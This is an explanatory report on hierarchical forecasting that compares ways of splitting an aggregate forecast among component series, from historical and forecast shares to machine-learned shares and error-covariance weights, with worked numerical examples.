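# Splitting an aggregate forecast among its component series with a covariance matrix of forecast errors

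## The problem and the quantities it needs

Hierarchical forecasting deals with groups of time series in which some series are sums of others. A time series is a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly sales, and such sums are common when things are counted by place or by kind. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2010) mentions a maker of disposable tableware who wanted forecasts of all its paper plates, of each type of plate, and of each type at each distribution outlet. Forecasts made separately for the total and its parts generally don't add up, so a firm that buys cardboard according to one forecast and fills its warehouses according to another is using inconsistent plans. The top-down remedy is to keep the forecast of the total and divide it among the parts. Dividing it well takes some knowledge of how wrong the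 forecasts of the parts tend to be, and of whether they tend to be wrong together.

### Why the total has a forecast of its own

A forecaster could forecast every part and add up the results, which is the bottom-up method, but the parts can be noisy. The Australian classification of occupations has 340 groups at its lowest level, and Hyndman and colleagues, who had to forecast job turnover for such groups, note that the lowest-level series can be short and volatile while their aggregate is fairly smooth. Summing partly cancels the ups and downs peculiar to one occupation but keeps a trend or season common to all of them, so the total is often easier to forecast. Large companies may also have a separate forecast of the total because teams in different departments forecast different levels, as Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2024) point out in *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation*.

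Forecasting only the total has drawbacks too. According to *Single level approaches*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, adding up the parts hides special events, and seasonal patterns that differ from one part to another. Economists were arguing about this trade-off by the 1960s. Some held that data on the parts were too error-prone to use, and others that adding them up discarded too much information. Forecasting both the total and the parts avoids this choice but gives two forecasts of the total, one made directly and one by summing the forecasts of the parts.

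*Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) explains why competent forecasts of a total and its parts may not add up. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the quantity's expected value given the available information. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the best possible forecasts would add up if they all used the same information. In practice, the forecast of each series usually comes from a model of that series' own past, so the forecasts rest on different information, and the models are imperfect. A gap between the total and the sum of the parts therefore means that some of the forecasts lack information or use it imperfectly, and the size of the gap is a rough clue to how far they fall short.

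### Series, forecasts and errors

The *base series* are the component series that are not broken down further. Their values in some future period form a column of numbers, b = (b₁, …, bₙ)′, where the prime turns a row into a column or a column into a row. An *aggregate* is the sum of some or all of the base series. The total is the aggregate of all the base series, a = b₁ + … + bₙ, or a = 1′b, where 1 is a column of ones.

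A hat marks a forecast. The *starting forecasts* b̂ are the forecasts of the base series before anyone has looked at the forecast of the total, and â is the aggregate forecast. Forecasts are *coherent* when they add up as the series themselves do. The *discrepancy* is the amount by which they fail to:

d = â − 1′b̂.

A positive discrepancy means that the aggregate forecast is higher than the starting forecasts imply.

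The term "base forecast" is confusing because in the literature it means any forecast that goes into the adjustment, including the forecast of the total, not just forecasts of base series. Hollyman and colleagues think "base" is the obvious name for the lowest series and regret that it was already taken, so they call the input forecasts "exogenous". Nguyen and colleagues mention "raw" as another name, and the OTexts chapter uses "initial" for the forecasts from which it computes shares. In this report, "starting forecast" always means a forecast of a base series.

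The *forecast error* of a base series is its actual value minus its forecast, eᵢ = bᵢ − b̂ᵢ, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The *variance* of an error is the average squared difference between the error and its average. When the errors average zero, the variance is the average squared error, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, gives the typical size of an error in the same units as the series.

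The *covariance* of two errors is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two forecasts tend to be too low together and too high together, negative if one tends to be too low when the other is too high, and zero if there is no linear tendency either way. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to interpret.

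The *error covariance matrix* W is a square table of these variances and covariances. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of eᵢ with eⱼ. The variances are on the diagonal, because the covariance of an error with itself is its variance. In symbols, W = Var(b − b̂). Many papers use W for a bigger matrix that also has rows and columns for the errors of the aggregate forecasts. Here W covers only the errors of the starting forecasts, and is the matrix that Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2021), in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*, write with a subscript b.

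### A worked example

Suppose a company sells three products, and count the sales in thousands of units. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to come out evenly.) The starting forecasts for next month are 100, 60 and 40, which sum to 200. Someone else in the company has forecast total sales directly, and got 215. The discrepancy is 15. Past errors of the starting forecasts suggest this W:

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
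|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 16 | 6 | −2 |
| Product 2 | 6 | 25 | −1 |
| Product 3 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

The diagonal entries are the variances 16, 25 and 3, which correspond to typical misses of 4, 5 and about 1.7 thousand units. Product 2 has the least certain forecast, although product 1 sells much more. Product 3 sells two thirds as much as product 2, but its forecast typically misses by only about a third as much. Sales volume therefore doesn't determine how uncertain a forecast is, and this matters for much of what follows.

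The off-diagonal 6 means that the forecasts of products 1 and 2 tend to be wrong in the same direction, perhaps because both products depend on the weather. The tendency is mild, with a correlation of 6/(4 × 5) = 0.3. The −2 and −1 mean that product 3 tends weakly to do better than forecast when the others do worse. The table is symmetric because the covariance of two errors doesn't depend on their order.

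The nine entries of the covariance matrix add up to 50, which is the variance of the *summed error*, e₁ + e₂ + e₃, the amount by which the sum of the starting forecasts misses the actual total. Its standard deviation is about 7.1. If the aggregate forecast of 215 turned out to be exactly right, the summed error would equal the discrepancy, 15, or about twice the standard deviation. That would be an unusual but plausible month. The starting forecasts would then be 15 too low in total, and splitting the discrepancy means guessing which of them are too low and by how much.

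Leaving out the covariances in this example would change the variance of the summed error little, since the diagonal alone adds up to 44, but only because there are just three series. *Hierarchies Everywhere* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2022) takes an example with 1,000 products from an older textbook. Demand for each product is a known average plus two random terms, one with variance 99 that is specific to the product and one with variance 1 that affects every product equally. Each forecast error then has variance 100, and any two errors have a covariance of 1. That is a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a chart of two products. But W has 1,000 entries on the diagonal and 999,000 off it, so the variance of the summed error is 100,000 + 999,000 = 1,099,000. Setting the covariances to zero would give 100,000, which is too low by a factor of about 11.

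Covariances also let a new forecast of one series update the forecast of another, and this use matters more for splitting. In a small example from the 2024 paper by Hollyman and colleagues, two series A and B both have a starting forecast of 0 and an error variance of 1, and their errors have a covariance of 0.5. A new forecast then puts A at 0.1. Although it covers only A, the forecast of B should move to 0.05, because when A comes in above its forecast, B tends to do so as well, by half as much.

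### The general form of an adjustment

Most methods for making forecasts coherent fit a single template, and two matrices are enough to write it down. The *summing matrix* S turns the base series into the full list of series, aggregates included. For the three products, with the total listed first:

```
      [ 1  1  1 ]
S  =  [ 1  0  0 ]
      [ 0  1  0 ]
      [ 0  0  1 ]
```

The top row adds up the products, and each of the other rows copies one of them. With more levels, S has more rows at the top. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto write out a hierarchy of five base series A to E in which X = A + B, Y = C + D + E and the total is X + Y. Its S has eight rows and five columns: a row of five ones for the total, the rows (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) for X and Y, and five rows that copy the base series. They point out that X and its two parts form a smaller problem of the same kind, as do Y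 and its three parts, so a method that works for one total and its parts can also be used further down the tree.

Now stack all the input forecasts in one column in the same order, ŷ = (215, 100, 60, 40)′. A linear method computes adjusted forecasts of the base series, marked with a tilde, as fixed combinations of these inputs:

b̃ = Gŷ.

G has one row per base series and one column per input forecast. Multiplying Gŷ by S gives a complete set of forecasts, ỹ = SGŷ. These are coherent for any G, because S sums the base forecasts to get the aggregate. Hyndman and colleagues, who set out this form, call the matrix P instead of G. The methods differ only in G. In bottom-up forecasting, the first column of G is all zeros, so the aggregate forecast is ignored, and the other columns copy the starting forecasts of the base series.

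In a top-down split, the adjusted forecasts must add up to the aggregate forecast as given, here 215, which is a stricter requirement than coherence. For this to hold whatever the forecasts are, the first column of G must sum to one and each of the other columns to zero. Many different splits meet the requirement, including (215, 0, 0). Ideally, a split should also be accurate, have no systematic error if its inputs have none, and not predict negative sales, but adding up guarantees none of these properties. Full reconciliation drops the requirement and lets the total change along with the parts.

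### Splitting the whole or splitting the gap

There are two ways to keep the aggregate forecast of 215. The first is to split the whole total using proportions p that sum to one, taken from past sales or from the starting forecasts, which gives b̃ = pâ. The second is to keep the starting forecasts b̂ and split only the discrepancy d, using weights g that sum to one, which gives b̃ = b̂ + gd.

The proportions serve different purposes in the two formulas, as an equal three-way split shows. Splitting the whole total equally gives about 71.7 for every product, which is unreasonable for products expected to sell 100, 60 and 40. Splitting the discrepancy equally adds 5 to each starting forecast, giving 105, 65 and 45, which are reasonable forecasts, though they may not be the best available. In the first method, p has to reflect everything known about the relative size of the products, whereas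 in the second the starting forecasts already do, so g only has to reflect which of them are probably wrong. W describes the forecast errors, and the weights derived from it are the covariance shares.

The second method comes from national accounting, which applied it to estimates rather than forecasts. During the Second World War, Richard Stone and James Meade built accounts of the British economy in which every outlay also had to appear as somebody's receipt. Because each account was filled in independently, the accounts could be checked against one another, as Deaton explains in *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)*. Real figures fail such checks. *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) introduced a technique for adjusting them until they balance. *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts* (Egginton,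 1990) gives the principle, which is to move the figures as little as possible, with distance measured so that the less reliable ones take more of the adjustment. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto trace the formula for splitting a discrepancy back to this work. Nguyen and colleagues stress that forecasters have a great advantage over Stone, because they can check whether the adjustment helped once next month's sales are known, whereas the true values of the national accounts never become known. The other source is Bayesian forecasting, which treats the starting forecasts as a provisional belief, with stated uncertainty, and revises it using new information. In their textbook on the subject, West and Harrison start with means and a covariance matrix for the base series, then work out what an outside forecast of an aggregate implies for every part. Hollyman and colleagues complain, with some justification,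 that the recent literature has tended to neglect this treatment.

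## Splitting the total by historical or forecast shares

If the proportions p in the split b̃ = pâ are historical shares, computed from past data, G has p as its first column and zeros everywhere else, so nobody has to forecast the base series at all. The drawback is that a great deal then depends on the shares. Let sⱼ = bⱼ/a be the share that series j turns out to have. The error of its forecast is

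bⱼ − pⱼâ = pⱼ(a − â) + (sⱼ − pⱼ)a.

The first term is the product's portion of the error in the total forecast. The second is the error from using the wrong share, and it remains even when the forecast of the total is perfect. If the company sells 215 thousand units, as forecast, an error of five percentage points in a product's share puts that product's forecast off by 10.75 thousand units.

### Shares from past data

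There are two common ways to get a share out of T past periods. One is to work out the series' share in each period and average the results:

pⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ bⱼ,ₜ/aₜ.

The other is to add up the series over all the periods and divide by the sum of the totals:

pⱼ = Σₜ bⱼ,ₜ / Σₜ aₜ.

OTexts lists these as "average historical proportions" and "proportions of the historical averages". The names are easy to mix up, so call them the average share and the pooled share. They agree when every period has the same total, and can differ a good deal when the totals vary. Suppose the company with three products had these sales, in thousands of units (again invented):

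| Month | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Total | Product 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 78 | 42 | 30 | 150 | 52% |
| October | 72 | 48 | 30 | 150 | 48% |
| November | 75 | 45 | 30 | 150 | 50% |
| December | 180 | 180 | 90 | 450 | 40% |

The average shares are (0.475, 0.325, 0.20) and the pooled shares are (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). Pooling weights each month's share by that month's total. December accounts for half of all sales in the table, so it has half the weight in the pooled shares, compared with a quarter in the average shares. For the aggregate forecast of 215, the pooled shares give forecasts of (96.75, 75.25, 43), and the average shares give about (102.1, 69.9, 43).

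Whether average or pooled shares are better depends on the period being forecast. A month with sales of 215 looks more like October than December, which favours the average shares here. Pooled shares are safer when sales are sparse. If the whole product line sells a single item in a week, that item has a share of 100%, and the average share gives that week as much weight as any other. In a week with no sales, the share is undefined.

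Both formulas became established through Gross and Sohl's *Disaggregation methods to expedite product line forecasting* (1990). Gross and Sohl wanted to save work for firms with many closely related products by forecasting the whole product line and dividing up the result. They compared these divided forecasts with individual forecasts of each product, and borrowed several of their methods from research on combining forecasts. They also looked for features of the data that a forecaster could use to decide when dividing is worthwhile and which method to use, which suggests that they didn't expect one method to suit every product line. Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and Shang, in *hts*, a paper about their software package of that name, credit Gross and Sohl with 21 methods, two of which proved promising and simple to use. Those two are the average share (their method A) and the pooled share (their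 method F).

Neither formula allows for seasons. Kahn (1998), in *Revisiting top-down versus bottom-up forecasting*, objects that a top-down split assumes one seasonal pattern for all the series, which is often false. If ice cream and soup share a total, fixed shares will make soup sales rise in July. The simple repair is to compute separate shares for each season s, using only past periods from that season:

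pⱼ,ₛ = Σₜ∈ₛ bⱼ,ₜ / Σₜ∈ₛ aₜ.

Using the shares in the table, the company would split next December's total by (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and an autumn month's total by (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). But three years of monthly data contain only three Decembers, so each seasonal share is much noisier than a share computed from all 36 months.

When the mix drifts slowly, the remedy is instead to give recent periods more weight. In *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026) halve the weight of a day's sales for every 28 days of age, a figure they describe as a heuristic. With a short half-life, the shares adapt quickly to changes but are estimated from less data, the same trade-off as with seasonal shares.

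### Shares from the starting forecasts

Weighting recent data more heavily still only reacts to changes that have already happened. Athanasopoulos, Ahmed and Hyndman (2009), in *Hierarchical forecasts for Australian domestic tourism*, proposed taking the shares from forecasts instead. Tourism shows why one might want this. If trips to one region have been growing faster than trips to the rest of the country, that region's share of the national total should keep rising, and an average over past years will be too low. A forecast of the region's own series can continue the trend. The formula is

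pⱼ = b̂ⱼ / 1′b̂, and therefore b̃ⱼ = b̂ⱼ × â/(1′b̂).

Splitting the total by forecast shares multiplies every starting forecast by the same factor. In the running example, the factor is 215/200 = 1.075, so the starting forecasts of 100, 60 and 40 become 107.5, 64.5 and 43.

The pooled historical shares gave 96.75, 75.25 and 43. Product 3 gets the same amount under both methods because its forecast share, 40/200, equals its historical share. The amounts for the other two differ considerably because the starting forecasts put product 1 at 50% of sales, up from 45% in the past, and product 2 at 30%, down from 35%. The historical split ignores these changes. It puts product 1 below its starting forecast of 100, even though the total is 15 higher than the sum of the starting forecasts, and it raises product 2's forecast by a quarter. This is a serious mistake if the forecast changes in shares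 reflect a real trend. If they reflect only noise, the historical shares may do better.

Splitting by forecast shares adds 7.5, 4.5 and 3 to the three starting forecasts, in proportion to expected sales, regardless of how reliable each one is. Product 3's forecast rises by 3, although it is typically off by only about 1.7, while product 2's is typically off by 5 and rises by 4.5. This split would make sense if all the starting forecasts were too low by the same percentage, as they might be after an unforeseen economic upturn.

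Scaling keeps positive starting forecasts positive. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) derives this property while proving that splitting by forecast shares is a limiting case of weighted least squares, the family that also includes the error-covariance formula. But a starting forecast of zero stays at zero, however large the discrepancy. The method also works badly for quantities that can be negative, such as profits. If two divisions have starting forecasts of 100 and −90, which sum to 10, and the aggregate forecast is 15, scaling multiplies each starting forecast by 15/10 = 1.5. The forecasts become 150 and −135, so they change by a total of 95 to remove a discrepancy of 5.

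### Deeper hierarchies

With more than one level below the total, Athanasopoulos and colleagues' method works downwards from the top, one parent at a time. Take again the hierarchy in which X = A + B, Y = C + D + E and the total is X + Y, and suppose the forecasts are as follows:

| Series | Total | X | Y | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 215 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 15 |

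The forecasts of X and Y sum to 200, so both get multiplied by 1.075, which makes X 129 and Y 86. The next step divides the 129 between A and B in the ratio 60 to 40, giving 77.4 and 51.6, and divides the 86 among C, D and E in the same manner. The share of A in the total is therefore a product of two shares:

p_A = Â/(Â + B̂) × X̂/(X̂ + Ŷ) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

In general, there is one such fraction for each level below the total. The numerator is the forecast of the base series or of its ancestor at that level, and the denominator is the sum of the forecasts of all series with the same parent.

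Dividing the total among the five base series in one step would give A only 60/180 of it, or about 71.7. The results differ because only the level-by-level method uses the forecast of X, which is 120, while A and B add up to 100. Whether this helps depends on how accurate that forecast is.

The procedure requires a tree, in which every series has exactly one parent. The Australian infant deaths that Hyndman and colleagues work with don't form a tree, because they are counted by both sex and state. A forecaster could divide the national total by sex and then by state, or by state and then by sex, and the two orders will generally give different forecasts.

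### Where each kind of share fits

Historical shares are right if the mix of series stays constant apart from random variation, or, when the shares are seasonal, if it repeats with the seasons. This is a strong assumption, but the method needs only a forecast of the total. That helps a big retailer, which may have to update around a billion forecasts for individual products in individual stores every day or week, according to a figure that Zambon and colleagues cite. Forecast shares let the mix change, but they need a forecast of every series, and their accuracy depends on those forecasts. OTexts reports that they tend to work better than historical shares, and they did well on the Australian tourism data. Either kind of split can be biased even if all the forecasts used are unbiased.

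Historical shares suit series with sparse counts. A product that sells on one day in twenty shows no trend or seasonality that a model could estimate, but its share of a year's sales is stable. The resulting forecast may be 0.05 units a day, which is a sensible average, but a shop deciding how much to stock needs the probabilities of selling none, one or two units, which a fixed share doesn't provide.

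Shares are harder to set for new products. Forecast Pro, a seller of forecasting software, describes a maker of laser printers that keeps a product line for years but often replaces the models in it. Two new models have replaced two old ones, and their histories are too short to show a seasonal pattern, although the line as a whole has a long history. A top-down split applies the line's seasonal pattern to the new models. Shares computed from the line's whole history would assign most of next year's sales to printers the company no longer makes, so the shares have to come from the few months since the launch or from rough starting forecasts of the new models' average sales.

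Packages in both R and Python can split a total by shares. In R, the function `top_down()`, which OTexts uses, offers average shares, pooled shares and forecast shares, with forecast shares as the default. The *hts* package has the same choices under the names `tdgsa`, `tdgsf` and `tdfp`, where "gsa" and "gsf" stand for Gross and Sohl's methods A and F. The function `cstd()` in the R package FoReco requires only the forecast of the total and a set of weights, as Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*. This makes it the natural choice for seasonal shares or any others that a forecaster has computed separately. The Python packages are scikit-hts and HierarchicalForecast, and Nixtla's *Geographical Hierarchical Forecasting on Australian Tourism Data* gives a worked example using HierarchicalForecast.

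### Learning the shares

A promotion can change the series' shares for only a week or two, too briefly for historical averages to capture and perhaps too irregularly for separate forecasts of each series to capture. Abolghasemi, Hyndman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning applications in time series hierarchical forecasting*, predicted the shares directly. They used 120 weeks of breakfast product sales, in 61 groups of series, from a manufacturer that supplied two Australian retailers through 12 distribution centres. For each retailer, they trained a model to predict the centres' shares from the retailer's total sales. They then forecast those total sales and used the forecast as the model's input to predict future shares.

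Such a model can learn the pattern in the table of monthly sales above, where product 1 has about half of the sales when the total is 150 and 40% when it is 450. A straight line through those points puts its share at about 47.8% for a total of 215. Abolghasemi and colleagues used more flexible models: a neural network, support vector regression, and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

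Their cleanest comparison is with average historical shares applied to essentially the same retailer forecasts, so nearly all of the difference must come from the shares. They measured each error as a percentage of the mean of the forecast and the actual value, and reported medians. One week ahead, the median error for the distribution centres was 27.4% with historical shares and 25.5% with XGBoost. Averaged over eight weeks, the figures were 32.1% and 29.0%. Support vector regression did nearly as well as XGBoost, but the neural network barely improved on historical shares. The gains are useful, but they come from one company and a single eight-week test period.

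Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning*, criticised this approach for using information only from the parent series. Their alternative predicts each base series from the forecasts of all the series in the hierarchy and adds up the results. It can use more information, but it doesn't preserve the original forecast of the total, so it isn't a way of splitting that forecast.

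In *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting*, Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) kept the top-down form and predicted a probability distribution for the shares. The Dirichlet distribution is a natural choice because it produces sets of positive numbers that sum to one. It has one positive parameter per series. The average share of a series is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the larger that sum, the less the shares vary. Parameters of (9, 7, 4) give average shares of (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for the first share. Parameters of (90, 70, 40) give the same averages and reduce that standard deviation to 0.035.

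In Das and colleagues' model, a neural network computes the Dirichlet parameters for each future period. It first encodes each child series separately, using the child's past shares, the parent's past values, and outside information such as holidays. An attention layer then lets each child's encoding use information from the others, and a decoder turns the result into the parameters. The model also outputs a distribution for the parent's future values. Training maximizes the probability of the observed shares and parent values under these distributions. To produce a forecast, the program draws a random total for the top of the tree and random shares for each parent's children, then multiplies each parent's value by its children's shares, level by level. It repeats this many times, and in every draw the children add up to their parent. One network handles all the parents in the tree, so its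 size doesn't grow with the number of series.

Das and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for splitting a total over forecasting each part. They consider a total that depends linearly on d known variables plus noise, and K parts whose shares vary at random around fixed averages. Let V be the sum of the variances of the shares, P the sum of the squared average shares, n the number of past periods, m the predictable part of the total's variance, and k the error that comes from estimating d coefficients from noisy data. Separate regressions for the parts have an expected excess error of at least

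(V + P)k,

while one regression for the total, combined with average historical shares, has

(V/n + P)k + (V/n)m.

Random swings in the mix add noise to each of the separate regressions, whereas averaging the shares over n periods divides the effect of those swings by n. In an extreme case, where the shares are very unequal and change completely from period to period, the separate regressions do worse by a factor on the order of the smaller of K and d. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the average mix never changes, which historical shares also require. It does not support learned shares in particular, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet extended it to predicted shares.

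The experiments support learned shares more directly. On sales data from Favorita, an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, Das and colleagues kept their model's forecasts of the total but replaced the learned shares with fixed historical ones. The average error score for the whole predicted distribution rose from 0.118 to 0.144. Removing only the attention layer raised it to 0.134, so part of the benefit comes from processing the child series together.

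*GMP-AR* (2024) applies the idea to temporal hierarchies, where the parts of a total are shorter periods, such as the days of a week. It feeds the predicted proportions into a larger neural network as one input among several. Zambon and colleagues returned to historical data. They object that Das and colleagues tested their model only on reduced versions of the retail datasets, with a few thousand series each, and that continuous proportions fit small counts poorly. If a shop sells three units in a category, those units can only be divided among the products in whole numbers.

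Zambon and colleagues' method uses past sales to estimate the probability of each pair of sales figures for two series, A and B. To split a total of z units, it randomly draws one of the possible divisions between A and B, with probability proportional to that of the pair. For more than two series, it repeats this step. For example, it splits the total sales of a Walmart department with 416 items between two groups of 208, then keeps halving the groups until it reaches single items. On the M5 data, a public set of Walmart sales with about 40,000 series, the method required forecasts of only 154 aggregate series and took about five minutes on a laptop. It would have come 11th among the 892 teams in the M5 forecasting competition on uncertainty. Zambon and colleagues compared it only with methods that run on a laptop at that scale, which excluded Das and colleagues' model, so it is unclear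 which of the two splits a total better.

Unlike a fixed share, this kind of split accounts for how variable each series is. Suppose A and B both sell 10 units on an average day and vary independently, but A's sales have a variance of 10 and B's a variance of 40. On a day when the total is 30, equal shares would assign 15 to each. With the distributions that Zambon and colleagues use, the average split is about 12 for A and 18 for B, because the extra 10 units are more likely to come from the more variable series.

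## Splitting the discrepancy by error covariances

In the example of A and B, A contributed a fifth of the variance of the total and received a fifth of the 10 extra units. The covariance split extends this rule to any number of series, including series whose forecast errors move together:

b̃ = b̂ + gd, where g = W1/(1′W1).

W1 is the vector of row sums of the error covariance matrix W, and 1′W1 is the sum of all entries in W. The covariance share of a series is therefore its row sum divided by that sum.

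For the three products, the row sums are 20, 30 and 0, and the grand total is 50. Dividing each row sum by the grand total gives shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so the discrepancy of 15 divides into 6, 9 and 0, and the forecasts become 106, 69 and 40. The shares apply only to the discrepancy. Applying them to the whole total of 215 would give product 3 a forecast of zero, although it normally sells about 40 thousand units.

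### Each share is a regression slope

Suppose for the moment that the aggregate forecast is exactly right. The forecaster then knows the summed error u = e₁ + … + eₙ in advance, because it equals the discrepancy. The only open question is how much of it came from each series. Take the guess for series i to be some multiple k of u, and assume that the errors average zero. The average squared miss is

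E(eᵢ − ku)² = Wᵢᵢ − 2kcᵢ + k²s,

where cᵢ is the covariance of eᵢ with u, and s is the variance of u. This is smallest at k = cᵢ/s. The covariance of eᵢ with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the terms, so cᵢ is the i-th row sum of W. Likewise, s is the sum of all the entries, and k is the covariance share gᵢ.

The ratio cᵢ/s is also the slope of the least-squares line through a plot of one product's past errors against the summed errors. Here are four months of invented errors:

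| Month | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 6 | −1 | 10 |
| February | −5 | −4 | −1 | −10 |
| March | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| April | 0 | −6 | 1 | −5 |

The forecaster gets product 1's slope by multiplying its error by the summed error in each month, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared summed errors: (50 + 50 + 0 + 0)/250 = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.6 for product 2 and 0 for product 3. The slopes always add up to one because the products' errors add up to the summed error, which is the variable the forecaster regresses them on.

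This shortcut saves memory when there are many series. A full covariance matrix for 100,000 series takes 40 gigabytes to store, according to the 2024 paper by Hollyman and colleagues. Splitting a single total requires only the covariance between each series' error and the summed error, and these 100,000 numbers fit in less than half a megabyte.

If the errors follow a multivariate normal distribution, gᵢd is the expected error of series i given the total, so no other guess has a smaller average squared error. West and Harrison's textbook gives the formula in this form. West (2020) restates it in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* and notes that it also holds for the multivariate t distribution, which produces more extreme errors. For other distributions, gᵢd is still the best guess proportional to the discrepancy, but the expected error may follow a curve, which can be laborious to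 find. When West simulated two skewed series and kept the outcomes whose sum fell within half a percent of the required total, only around 1% qualified. That fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of series grows.

Real aggregate forecasts are never exactly right, so Hollyman and colleagues add an assumption from West and Harrison. They assume that someone who knew the actual total would learn nothing more about the parts from the forecast of that total. The forecast then affects the parts only through what it implies about the total. If the forecaster accepts 215 as the expected total, which is a separate decision, the formula stays the same.

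This assumption fails if the person who forecast 215 was counting on, say, a promotion of product 2. The forecast then contains information specific to product 2, and shares based on ordinary months will wrongly assign some of the expected gain to product 1. It would be better to add the expected gain to product 2's starting forecast first, then split the remaining discrepancy.

A forecaster could regress each product's past errors on the past discrepancies instead of on the summed errors. Nguyen and colleagues show that the minimum trace method (MinT), the standard form of full reconciliation, is equivalent to this regression when it uses the unadjusted covariances of past errors. The two regressions are identical if the aggregate forecasts were always right. Otherwise, the discrepancy also includes the aggregate forecast's error, the slopes needn't add up to one, and the adjusted forecasts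 generally don't sum to 215.

### Zero and negative shares

Product 3 gets a share of zero, even though its forecast isn't perfect, because two effects cancel. High total sales are evidence that every product sold well, including product 3, and its variance of 3 measures this effect. But high total sales are mostly due to products 1 and 2, and product 3 tends to fall short of its forecast when they exceed theirs. The covariances of −2 and −1 measure this second effect. The row sum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the total doesn't help predict product 3's error.

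Another way to see this is to treat the split as an average of two forecasts. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2021), in *Understanding forecast reconciliation*, describe reconciliation as combining a direct forecast of each series with an indirect one implied by the adding-up constraint. The indirect forecast of a product is the aggregate forecast minus the starting forecasts of all the other products. For product 1, this is 215 − 60 − 40 = 115, compared with a direct forecast of 100. Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*, write out the average for two series, and the same algebra works for any number:

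b̃ᵢ = (1 − gᵢ) × direct + gᵢ × indirect.

This gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 115 = 106 for product 1 and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 69 for product 2. The indirect forecast for product 3 is 55. Even if the aggregate forecast is exact, the indirect forecast contains the errors of products 1 and 2, whose sum has a variance of 16 + 25 + 2 × 6 = 53. The direct forecast has an error variance of only 3. If the errors of product 3 were unrelated to the others, the indirect forecast should get a weight of 3/56, or about 5%, but the negative covariances eliminate that weight.

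A slightly stronger negative covariance makes product 3's share negative. If the covariance between products 1 and 3 is −4 instead of −2, the row sums become 18, 30 and −2, with a grand total of 46. The shares are about 0.39, 0.65 and −0.04, and the forecasts are 105.9, 69.8 and 39.3. Product 3 is expected to sell slightly less than its starting forecast, even though the total is higher. That makes sense if product 3 is a substitute for product 1, as umbrellas are for sunscreen, but not if the −4 is due to chance in a short history. With real data it's often hard to tell which.

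The covariance split can also produce negative forecasts, even when a product's share is positive. Suppose a product has a starting forecast of 5 and a share of 0.6. If the discrepancy is −10, its adjusted forecast is −1. West regards this as a serious limitation for commercial use, because sales are counts and can't be negative. The forecaster has to check for negative values and add a constraint if any appear, which isn't necessary with forecast shares.

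### Leaving out the covariances

Hollyman and colleagues used a simpler version in 2021 that divides the discrepancy in proportion to the error variances alone. For the three products, the variances of 16, 25 and 3 add up to 44, and the forecasts become about 105.5, 68.5 and 41.0. These are close to the full formula's forecasts. The main difference is that product 3 now gets 1 thousand units of the discrepancy, because this version ignores its negative covariances.

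In large hierarchies, the two versions can be far apart. Take again the 1,000 products whose demand has a specific variance of 99 each and a common component with a variance of 1, and suppose that one of the products is exceptionally erratic, with a specific variance of 9,900. By variances alone, it receives

9,901/(9,901 + 999 × 100) ≈ 9.0%

of the discrepancy. Its row sum in the full matrix is 9,901 + 999 = 10,900, out of a grand total of 1,108,801, so its covariance share is about 1.0%. Each of the other products gets about 0.1%.

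Among 1,000 products, the errors specific to each product mostly cancel in the sum, while the common error adds up. A large discrepancy is therefore probably due to the common error, which affects the erratic product no more than any other. The variances-only split still assigns nearly a tenth of the shortfall to the erratic product, so a manager who acted on it would probably overstock that product and understock the others.

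Whether the covariances are worth including depends on how well a forecaster can estimate them, but this example shows that correlations as small as 0.01 do not justify dropping them.

### The smallest change that makes the forecasts add up

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto reach the covariance split by Stone's route of moving the figures as little as possible. Write x = b̃ − b̂ for the changes, and measure their size by

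x′W⁻¹x,

where W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. If the errors are uncorrelated, this is simply x₁²/W₁₁ + x₂²/W₂₂ + …, so each change counts in proportion to the usual error of that forecast. Moving product 1 by 4 then counts as much as moving product 2 by 5. When errors are correlated, a set of changes also counts as smaller if it resembles the way the forecasts usually miss together.

The problem is to minimize x′W⁻¹x while keeping the sum of the changes equal to d. At the minimum, a small extra change must add the same amount to x′W⁻¹x whichever forecast it is applied to; otherwise, shifting some of the change to another series would reduce the total. This means W⁻¹x = λ1 for some number λ, and therefore x = λW1. The changes must sum to d, so λ = d/(1′W1), which gives the covariance split again. This derivation requires no particular distribution. If the errors are normal, however, a set of errors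 with a smaller x′W⁻¹x is also more probable, so the covariance split is the most likely set of errors that could have produced the discrepancy.

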